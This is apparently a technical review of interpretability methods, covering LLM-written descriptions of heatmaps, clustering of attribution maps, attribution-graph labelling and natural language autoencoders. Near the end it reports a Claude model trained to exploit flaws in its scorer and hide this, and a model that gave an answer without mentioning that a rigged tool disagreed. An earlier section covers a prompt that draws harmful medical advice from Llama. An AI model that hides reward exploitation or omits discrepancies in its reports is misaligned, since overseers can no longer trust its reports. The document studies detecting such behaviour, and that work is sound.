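People found GPT-3.5's sentences the easiest to understand on both datasets, and the most helpful. On the news articles, however, they guessed the predicted label slightly less accurately with the sentences than with heatmaps. They may have guessed better on film reviews partly because GPT-3.5 knew the predicted label and its sentences hinted at it. The researchers deleted the label and close synonyms, but a remark that certain words are associated with pleasant experiences still reveals the answer.

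The sentences also sometimes described the maps incorrectly. GPT-3.5 interpreted negative scores correctly for only 72.5% of the film reviews, partly because it mistook negative scores for negative sentiment. In one case it changed "good premise" to "bad premise".

In an automatic test, a second language model, T5, guessed BERT's label from the sentences alone. On film reviews, it was right 94.3% of the time with template sentences and 81.3% with GPT-3.5's. For news, the figures were 91.9% and 69.2%. Feldhus and colleagues take this as confirmation that GPT-3.5's sentences were less faithful, but the comparison may be unfair. The GPT-3.5 figures match 65 correct out of 80 and 83 out of 120, the sizes of the two sets in the human study. The template figures don't fit those sizes, which suggests that only GPT-3.5's sentences were tested on those sets. The researchers had deliberately included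 texts that BERT got wrong, which made up a quarter of the film set and almost half of the news set, and BERT's labels for such texts are probably harder to guess.

### Newer models make fewer errors of the same kind

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five models newer than GPT-3.5 on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. Each model received the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP scores, and wrote an explanation of up to 250 words. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation, which were then checked against the prompt for correctness.

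| Model | Correct values | Correct signs | Correct ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

These rates are per feature. If errors were independent, about 4% of Claude's explanations and 64% of GPT-4o mini's would have at least one of the three signs wrong. Errors probably cluster in the same explanations, which would make the real shares lower.

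Most of the sign errors made the explanation sound more sensible. In 86% of them, the language model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. For example, having one to five years' experience always counted in an employee's favour, but in 37 of 39 cases GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against them, reasoning that longer experience goes with stability. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods. These errors are especially harmful in debugging because a verbaliser that changes the map to fit common sense would hide odd highlights such as the name "charles".

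The study also includes real cases of explanations that added a cause. Several language models generated explanations for students that listed their poor health as a factor in the prediction, although the prompt specified that the predictive model had not used health. The researchers could catch this error because health was a listed variable with no score. If a variable did have a score, they would have had no similar record for checking a claim about how the predictive model used it.

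He and Martens use the extraction step both to count errors and to correct them. One language model writes the explanation, another extracts the claimed ranks, signs and values, and a simple rule compares them with the SHAP table. The first model then revises what it wrote about the features that the rule flagged. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of explanations with errors fell from 30 out of 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Adding an agent that gave detailed instructions for each correction left 9 with errors. Agents that requested smoother prose made the ranks less accurate on four of the five datasets.

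The same kind of extraction guided the revisions and produced the final score, so an error it missed would count as a success. Missed errors seem to be rare, since earlier validation found none. A more practical weakness is that the score treats a missing value as correct, so an explanation can avoid an error by replacing "four times a week" with "often".

These explanations covered only three or four features. In a map of a 1,000-token prompt, the score may be spread over hundreds of tokens. If 200 tokens shared the score equally, sentences that named three of them could be completely accurate but would have a coverage of only 1.5%.

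### Describing heatmaps over images

For images, a written summary could add information that the heatmap lacks. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, for example, it could identify which property of a fox's highlighted ear the model uses.

In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) try to get this information from the network. A class activation map is a weighted sum of the network's internal channels, each of which responds to certain visual patterns. TextCAM uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, to attach a meaning to each channel, then combines these meanings using the map's weights. The words therefore depend on what the network computed, although a channel that responds to several unrelated patterns could get a misleading description. Zhao and colleagues report that the method helps people understand the model and detects irrelevant signals.

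Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, instead show the Grad-CAM map to a language model that can read images. A coloured overlay can hide the object, so they black out the areas with low scores. If v is a pixel's score between 0 and 1, they multiply its brightness by

1 / (1 + exp(25 × (0.4 − v)))

A pixel with a score of 0.6 keeps 99% of its brightness, and one with a score of 0.2 keeps less than 1%. The researchers then judged 200 descriptions themselves. They accepted 85.6% of GPT-4o mini's descriptions of blacked-out images and 75.6% of its descriptions of overlays. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures were 79.4% and 54.2%. Newer models probably describe the images better, but a better description of a visible area, such as the fox's ear, still wouldn't show which properties of that area the network uses.

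### Clustering maps to find shortcuts

Summarizing heatmaps in sentences doesn't necessarily save time. At 250 words a minute, reading 10,000 explanations of 250 words would take 167 hours, twice as long as glancing at the brightest words on 10,000 heatmaps. Explanations of 50 words would take 33 hours. Saving more time requires reading fewer explanations.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, do this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which looks for groups of similar maps:

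1. Compute a map for every image of interest. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that AttnLRP adapts for transformers.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size and shape.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to one another and apply spectral clustering, which finds groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering computes from the similarities. The jump indicates how many well-separated groups there are.
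5. Show the groups to a person, if useful as a two-dimensional plot.

Suppose three maps highlight a horse and three highlight a corner of the picture. Two maps have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group and 0.05 if they are not. The simplest version of spectral clustering builds a table with each map's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and the negative of each pairwise similarity in the other cells. The eigenvalues of this table are 0, 0.3, 3.15, 3.15, 3.15 and 3.15. Two are much smaller than the rest, so there are two groups.

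Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older kind of image classifier that doesn't use a neural network, and found four groups of maps for the label "horse". One highlighted horses and riders, and one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a source tag in the corner of the picture, one in portrait and one in landscape photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

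Aeroplanes provide stronger evidence for SpRAy than the tag, which the researchers had already noticed by looking at individual maps. To recognise aeroplanes, a neural network was using the plain strips that software had added at the edges to make pictures square. Manual inspection of maps for all 20 labels had missed this, but the clusters revealed it. Changing how the software filled the strips strongly affected the network's output.

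SpRAy compares maps by position, which explains why the same tag produced two groups. It would work less well on a watermark whose position varies from picture to picture. Text presents the same problem because a suspicious word can appear anywhere in a prompt, so comparing token positions would put similar cases in different groups.

### Sorting cases by overlap with human annotations

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, sort maps by comparing them with parts of the input that people have marked as relevant. Let G be the marked parts and S the parts that the attribution method scores highly. The method calculates three fractions:

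IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Suppose a person has marked 100 pixels, the map highlights 50, and 40 are in both sets. IoU is 40 / 110 = 0.36, ground truth coverage is 0.40, and saliency coverage is 0.80. The map is mostly inside the marked area but covers less than half of it. Together with whether the model was right, such combinations define eight patterns:

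| Overlap | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two areas nearly match | Human aligned | Confuser |
| The map covers only part of the marked area | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| The two areas barely overlap | Sufficient context | Distractor |
| The map covers the marked area and much else | Context dependent | Context confusion |

A developer checking whether a model relies on shortcuts can start with the "sufficient context" pattern, in which the model was right but the map highlights something else. In a 30-minute session, a dermatologist used the patterns to examine a melanoma classifier. Several maps highlighted surrounding skin or objects that appeared only with benign lesions. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many such maps there were.

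In another session, a researcher re-examined film-style ratings of beer reviews and found that the model sometimes relied on general praise such as "beautiful" to predict a high score for appearance. The researcher also found reviews with wrong or incomplete annotations, which an earlier look through the unsorted file had missed. These sessions show that sorting can help users find problems, but with one user each and no comparison group, they don't show how much time it saves.

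The method must turn scores into a yes-or-no selection, which discards their sizes and sometimes their signs. It also needs annotations, which Boggust and colleagues acknowledge are rare outside research datasets. These annotations usually outline the whole object, but a person may need only part of it, or may need its surroundings, to recognise it.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues avoid the annotations by asking a language model whether the visible part of a partly blacked-out image fits the predicted label. They then count the images in a four-cell table, by whether the prediction was right and whether the visible area supported it. On 200 images, GPT-4o mini's scores correlated at 0.54 with the researchers' own, compared with 0.71 between researchers.

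They also trained 31 classifiers of cats and dogs, some on pictures in which every cat had a red dot in the corner. The share of cases that the table flagged as problems correlated with whether the training pictures had dots, with a magnitude of 0.70. This is encouraging, but a red dot far from the animal is an easy shortcut to spot. A classifier that identified cats by their collars could still score well, because the visible area would contain most of a cat.

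### Comparing whole models

*ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that turns attribution maps into data for another program, so nobody reads them. The method gives a language model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and uses gradient times input to score how much each question token contributed to the log-probability of each answer option.

Different models split text into tokens differently, so ABLE spreads each token's score evenly over its characters and adds up the character scores in each word. If one model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" with scores of 0.2 and 0.5, the word gets 0.7, which can be compared with the score from a model that treats it as one token. All models are given the same questions, so ABLE avoids the problem of matching positions that affects SpRAy on text.

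The result is a list of roughly 100,000 numbers per model. Multiplying the list by a table of random numbers shortens it to 256 numbers while approximately preserving the distances between models. Wang, Hou and colleagues did this for 239 open models in 18.5 hours on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, or under five minutes per model. Two methods that compare only the models' outputs took 6.5 and 9.8 hours.

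The main test was to predict whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. ABLE was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the best alternative and 72.1% for the better of the two output-based methods. Each test set had only about 27 pairs, so the lead over the best alternative is between one and two pairs. Always answering "unrelated" would be right about two thirds of the time.

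In a search for the origins of poorly documented models, ABLE matched each of three models called Dolly most closely to a Pythia model of the corresponding size. The weights in a typical layer differed by only about 1% between the matched models. Each output-based method found the same match for just one of the three. Wang, Hou and colleagues caution that similar training data or architectures can also produce similar maps, so a match justifies investigation but doesn't prove copying.

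ABLE serves a different purpose from SpRAy. A small distance shows that two models distribute credit similarly, but it doesn't show which words they rely on or whether they should rely on them. The random multiplication mixes all the words together, so anyone who wants to know why two models differ has to go back to the word scores.

### The work left for a person

With SpRAy, a jump in the eigenvalues suggests how many groups there are, but the jump is seldom as clear in real data as in the example. Someone has to decide whether a small group is a separate strategy or noise, and whether two groups, such as the portrait and landscape tags, are really one. With Shared Interest, someone has to set the threshold for a high score and choose which patterns to examine.

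Naming a group also requires looking at examples and finding what they have in common. A language model could propose names, but it may give a plausible name instead of the right one, as the verbalisers did when features were surprising. It could easily give the name "sky" to a group of maps that highlight the edge of the picture, when the network is using the strips that the software added there.

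Checking the name given to a group of maps requires changing the input. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to cut out the tag, paste it onto a car, and fill the strips differently, and each test depended on a specific idea about the cause. Suppose a program sorts 10,000 maps into 20 groups. Glancing at 15 maps from each group, at 30 seconds per map, takes two and a half hours, and running one ten-minute test per group brings the total to just under six hours. Glancing at every map would take 83 hours.

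The saving depends on the problem forming its own group. If it affects ten maps that the program placed in a group of 500, a random sample of 15 from that group has only about a one in four chance of including any of them.

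## Attribution graphs: hours of manual labelling and the first automatic labels

A heatmap can show that a network relies on a fox's ear, but not whether it uses the ear's shape or its colour. To answer such questions, researchers apply gradient attribution to a model's internal components as well as its input. This produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are input tokens, internal components and outputs, and whose edges are weighted by how much one node contributed to the next. A graph for one short prompt can have more than a thousand nodes, and someone has to work out what they do.

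### Scoring every component with one backward pass

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly, but it takes one run of the model per component. The MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which process each token separately, have about 459,000 neurons per token. Patching every neuron for a ten-token prompt would therefore take about 4.6 million runs.

A backward pass goes through all of these neurons on its way from the output to the input, so it gives every neuron's slope at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, score each neuron by

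score = activation × slope of the output with respect to the activation

This is gradient times input applied to an internal activation, so it can misjudge the effect of setting that activation to zero. Suppose the output is ReLU(a + b − 3) and both components have an activation of 2. The output is 1 and its slope with respect to a is 1, so a scores 2 × 1 = 2. But setting a to zero lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0, which is half the estimated drop.

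IG can correct this. As a goes from 0 to 2 with b fixed, the slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. Giving every component its own path would again require separate runs for each one, so in practice many components move along one shared path. With ten steps, scoring them all takes ten pairs of forward and backward passes instead of one.

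A graph also needs weights for its connections, and one backward pass from a component gives the weights of all the connections leading into it. Between two layers of 1,000 components each, there are a million possible connections. Testing them one at a time takes a million runs, the gradient method takes 1,000 backward passes, and ten-step IG takes 10,000 pairs of forward and backward passes. IG is far faster than direct testing for the full set, though it is slower for a single connection, which takes ten pairs of passes instead of one run.

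Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, timed such methods on 17 benchmark cases with known connections. The plain gradient method averaged 33.7 seconds and 3.61 wrong connections per case, while the IG version averaged 49.1 seconds and 2.98 wrong connections. The extra time is small for a method that repeats the passes at every step, probably because the benchmark models are so small that other work takes up much of the running time.

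Their own method, CircuitLasso, took 16.3 seconds and got 3.16 wrong. It records activations on many inputs and fits a regression that predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components, so it needs no backward passes. This gives one graph for a whole task rather than one for each prompt. The graph can include coincidental links. In a model that judges grammar, for example, it linked words ending in "-self" to hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues say this is because the two often appear together in the training data.

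### From scores to Dallas, Texas and Austin

Neurons are hard to interpret as graph nodes because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. A feature is more likely than a neuron to respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. One public set for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, has roughly 2.5 million features. The second network only approximates the model, so a graph of features can miss part of the model's computation.

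The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Producing a readable graph for it takes five steps:

1. Run the model and choose the outputs to explain. Arora and colleagues add up the scores of the five most likely next tokens.
2. Score every component by its contribution to that total, and discard the weak ones. Arora and colleagues keep neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of the total.
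3. Compute the weights of the connections among the remaining components.
4. Find out what each component responds to, and group those with similar roles into supernodes.
5. Label the supernodes, then test the labels by changing the activations.

In the first stage of the labelled graph, "Dallas" activates a supernode for Texas. In the second, that supernode combines with one that promotes the names of capitals to produce "Austin". Labels distinguish features that represent a concept from features that make the model more likely to write it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" are separate supernodes.

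Both the feature-based graphs and those of Arora and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can show that information about Dallas moved to a later token, but not why attention moved it there.

Software does the first three steps quickly. Arora and colleagues traced graphs for 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four GPUs. The fourth step is slow because a person has to read text examples that activate each component and compare them with the rest of the graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 research for an estimate of one to two researcher-hours to annotate a graph fully. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives a figure of about two hours, taken from a recorded panel discussion.

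At that rate, annotating 10,000 graphs would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or at least five years of full-time work. Glancing at 10,000 heatmaps would take 83 hours. The technique's developers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the other graphs take just as long to read, each satisfying explanation takes four to eight hours on average.

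### Probe prompting: grouping features by their response to new prompts

Birardi and Paulo's method, first released in November 2025, uses a language model to write new prompts but does the grouping with fixed rules. The language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short "probes" about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software then measures how strongly each feature responds to each word of each probe.

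The probes help because a single prompt often leaves a feature's role ambiguous. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is most active on the word "is", so it could be a detector for "is". On the probes, it peaks on "is", "the" and "as" where "capital" is about to appear, so the rules label it "Say (capital)".

| Role | Behaviour on the probes | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary | Peaks on one particular content word | Same peak word on at least 80% of probes |
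| Say X | Peaks on words like "is" or "the" near a content word | Peaks almost always on such words, in layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | Active across much of the text | Median sparsity below 0.45 |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | Most remaining features |

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher who doubts a label can see which threshold produced it, which is harder when a language model does the grouping. However, Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds on a few pilot graphs and did not measure how much changing them would alter the groups. The list of words like "is" and "the" is also specific to English.

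On the Dallas graph, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while the human annotation of the same prompt has 21 features in five. The automatic groups carry 53% of the influence from the input to the output, compared with 30% for the human groups. The automatic groups should carry more because they contain about 22 times as many features, so this comparison doesn't show that they are better.

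The swap test is more informative. It weakens the supernodes for one state, strengthens those for another, and checks whether the model outputs the other state's capital. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about the 49 other states. They succeeded for 40 states with the automatic supernodes for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and for 38 with the human ones. Random sets of features never worked, and choosing the most influential features regardless of label worked for at most six states. The human result also depends partly on automatic labelling, because the automatic method supplied the supernodes for the 49 other states in both cases. The test is still good evidence that the automatic labels identify features the model uses to produce the answer.

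The method also redirected 73% of all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features. In three other domains, the success rates were 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names, compared with 0%, 8% and 1% for random features. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes and searched for a suitable strength, counting a pair as a success if any attempt worked. The random features also got repeated attempts, so the comparison is fair, but someone using the labels once, with default settings, should expect a lower success rate.

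They found that in three of the four domains, changing random features suppressed the original answer more than changing the labelled ones did, although it rarely produced the intended new answer. A fall in the probability of the right answer is therefore weak evidence for a label in other studies too, because damage to almost any part of the model could cause it.

Processing one prompt takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single graphics chip, excluding the swap tests, so 10,000 prompts would take 2,300 to 4,000 hours. That is still a lot of computing, but it can run on many chips in parallel.

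### ADAG: clustering neurons by what drives them and what they do

Examples of text that activate a neuron usually draw attention to the word where it is active and the words just before it. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. ADAG therefore describes each neuron with an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of gradient-based scores. One list shows how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other shows how much the neuron contributed to each candidate next token.

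To compare two neurons, ADAG measures the similarity a of their input lists and the similarity c of their output lists, on a scale from −1 to 1. It replaces negative values with zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

Suppose "Dallas" activates both neurons, so a is 0.9, but one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so c is −0.8. The formula gives zero, so the neurons are unlikely to be grouped together. If c is 0.1, the formula gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. ADAG averages these similarities over many prompts and then applies spectral clustering, which SpRAy uses to group heatmaps.

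With 64 clusters, almost no two members of the same cluster had completely opposite effects on the output. With a standard clustering method applied to the same profiles, 10% of pairs within a cluster did. The clusters still overlap considerably, with a silhouette score of 0.19, where 1 means perfectly separated groups. A person also has to choose the number of clusters.

One language model then writes descriptions of each cluster, and another predicts the cluster's scores from each description. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, so this is a form of simulatability test. Arora and colleagues compared the results with those of a human expert on eight human-made supernodes for the Dallas prompt.

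| Supernode | Inputs, person | Inputs, LLM | Outputs, person | Outputs, LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Average of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The LLM's descriptions appear as good as the expert's for inputs and much better for outputs. But each LLM score is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score that the table reports, and Arora and colleagues note that going from 5 attempts to 20 helped substantially. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so it may have predicted better from descriptions in its own style. A fairer comparison would also give the expert several attempts and score all the descriptions on new prompts.

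Running the whole system on the Dallas prompt reproduced the two known stages. Normally the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results fit the labels. But only three of the 25 clusters listed for this prompt changed the probability of "Austin" by more than three percentage points, so a reader still has to find the important clusters among many weak ones.

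### When a label predicts the wrong effect

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a less familiar problem, a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice. They grouped the neurons into 20 clusters, then switched individual clusters off or doubled their activations, generating 50 responses each time. With no clusters changed, 28% of responses were harmful.

| Label | Harmful responses, cluster off | Harmful responses, cluster doubled |
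| --- | --- | --- |
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The system succeeded in the first two rows. Starting from about 150 variants of the prompt, it found one cluster that responds to "pills" and suppresses harmful advice, and another that responds to "ridiculous" and encourages it. Switching off the "pills" cluster also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%, but that increase is too small to account for the rise to 88%.

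The last two labels suggest the wrong effects. If "medication safety deflection" deflected dangerous requests, switching it off should have led to more harmful advice, but there was none. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made harmful advice rarer, but made it twice as common. The label "urgent medication reminders" is also doubtful, since Arora and colleagues think this cluster handles general instruction-following.

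The scoring method would not catch such errors, because it scores descriptions on how well they predict which tokens activate a cluster and which next tokens the cluster promotes. A description can score well and still be wrong about what the cluster does over a whole response. In this experiment, only changing the activations revealed the problem.

### Letting a language model do the grouping

Patel and colleagues use the simplest of the three methods. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature from five examples of text that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

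1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes supernodes and names them.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and can leave a feature ungrouped.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

Labelling a graph this way costs about $0.05 if it has 40 to 80 features and $0.60 if it has about 585. Labelling 10,000 graphs would cost between $500 and $6,000.

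Patel and colleagues compared the results with existing human annotations of 15 graphs. They gave an LLM the description of a supernode and asked it which one of ten features belonged to that supernode. In another test, the LLM had to pick which five of ten texts activated the supernode's features.

| Who made the groups | Right feature | Right texts | Features per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
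| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are as interpretable as the human ones, but neither test measures whether the groups are the same. The feature test also favours GPT-5 mini, which formed its groups from the same kind of short description that the test uses. People could also consider where a feature is active and what it connects to. If they grouped two features because both pass on the same information, but the features' descriptions looked different, the group would score badly even if it was correct. The text test relies less directly on feature descriptions, and on that test the automatic and human groups did equally well.

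The method also did well on 100 two-step questions about capitals, half involving US states and half countries. It found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the method failed to group, and in the third there was no such feature. Suppressing the supernode made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made that answer more likely. Given Birardi and Paulo's results with random features, the effect of amplifying is better evidence than the effect of suppressing.

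The 97% probably overstates how well the method would do on an unfamiliar task, because the instructions to GPT-5 mini include advice that suits this task, such as preserving intermediate reasoning steps and keeping groups for neighbouring states. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture structure that earlier research had established. A label like "numbers" would hide the difference between a feature that tracks the size of a sum and one that tracks its last digit. The method ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections, all of which could help separate the two.

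### Searching 1,000 graphs for two interesting ones

Cheap labels let researchers look for surprises in graphs that nobody would have had time to read. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia, which would have cost about $50 at their lower price. GPT-5.4 then rated how interesting each labelled graph was. The researchers used these ratings to select ten graphs to look at, and found two of them interesting.

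In one example, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" and the model predicted "Fork". Several supernodes about rivers were active, although the passage doesn't mention water. When Patel and colleagues let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was planning to mention a river. The river features may instead only help predict "Fork", a common word in river names, without any plan for the words after it. Suppressing those features after "Fork" and checking whether the model still names a river would help decide between these explanations.

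The other graph was for a sentence about the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes* winning an Academy Award. It had separate supernodes for several award categories, such as animation and documentary, which suggests that the model represented several possible continuations at once.

Annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours, so annotating all 1,000 would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours, compared with 10 to 20 hours for the ten that the filter kept. The researchers don't report reading a random sample of the 990 rejected graphs, so it is unknown how many interesting cases the filter missed. GPT-5.4 also rated labels that it couldn't check against the model, which is a usual limitation of LLM judges. A wrong label could make an ordinary graph look surprising or a surprising one look ordinary.

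The three methods have mostly been tried on small models and similar questions:

| | Probe prompting | ADAG | Grouping by GPT-5 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for grouping | Responses to new prompts | Gradient scores for inputs and outputs | Written descriptions of features |
| What forms the groups | Fixed rules | Clustering | A language model |
| Main model | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-2-2B |
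| Main tasks | Two-step factual questions | Capitals, harmful medical advice | Capitals, Wikipedia passages |

Arora and colleagues also ran ADAG on Qwen3 32B, so the method works on somewhat larger models. Researchers already know what the graph for capitals should contain, which makes capitals a convenient test but also makes it easy to tune a method until it finds the expected answer. The labels were less reliable in the medical example, which is closer to real use.

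### Translating activations into text without a graph

Natural language autoencoders skip the graph altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. The verbaliser receives one activation, the full vector of numbers at one token in one layer, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. If h is the original vector and ĥ is the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

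‖h − ĥ‖²

so descriptions that preserve more information earn a higher reward. The versions trained on Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Unlike the verbalisers for heatmaps, this one works from the model's activations and needs no attribution scores.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes, without access to the data that had produced the motive. The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of trials with the method and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

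This is a clear improvement, although the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, the new tool gave no advantage, because that data contained documents describing the flaws and a plain text search was enough. When the agent could also search the data from later stages of training, it mostly looked there instead, and the tool again raised its success rate. The method therefore seems most useful when a text search is unlikely to find the cause.

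The descriptions can also be false. Some quote sentences that aren't in the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but nobody can check a claim about the model's motives that way, so the researchers look for other evidence before relying on one.

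In one such case, the other evidence was an attribution graph. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions quickly suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and the graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the earlier result influenced the final answer more than the tool's output did.

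Producing the descriptions takes a lot of computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the main stage of training took 1.5 days on 16 graphics chips, or 576 chip-hours. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing one layer's activations at each token of a 1,000-token prompt and a 5,000-token response would produce 3 million tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model would take at least 240 seconds to generate them under the earlier assumptions, five times as long as one IG map of the whole response.

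Reading the descriptions would be a bigger problem, because 3 million tokens would take a person 150 hours at 250 words a minute, compared with 18 minutes for the prompt and response themselves. People therefore read the descriptions for only a few tokens, or have another language model search the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

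Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal that led to attribution graphs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand models' mechanisms, by breaking models into components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring internal activations. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less.

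Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour after it happens. Investigators often need to know which parts of the context led to a decision. A description of a single activation can suggest an answer, but attribution methods trace the activation back to the tokens that produced it.
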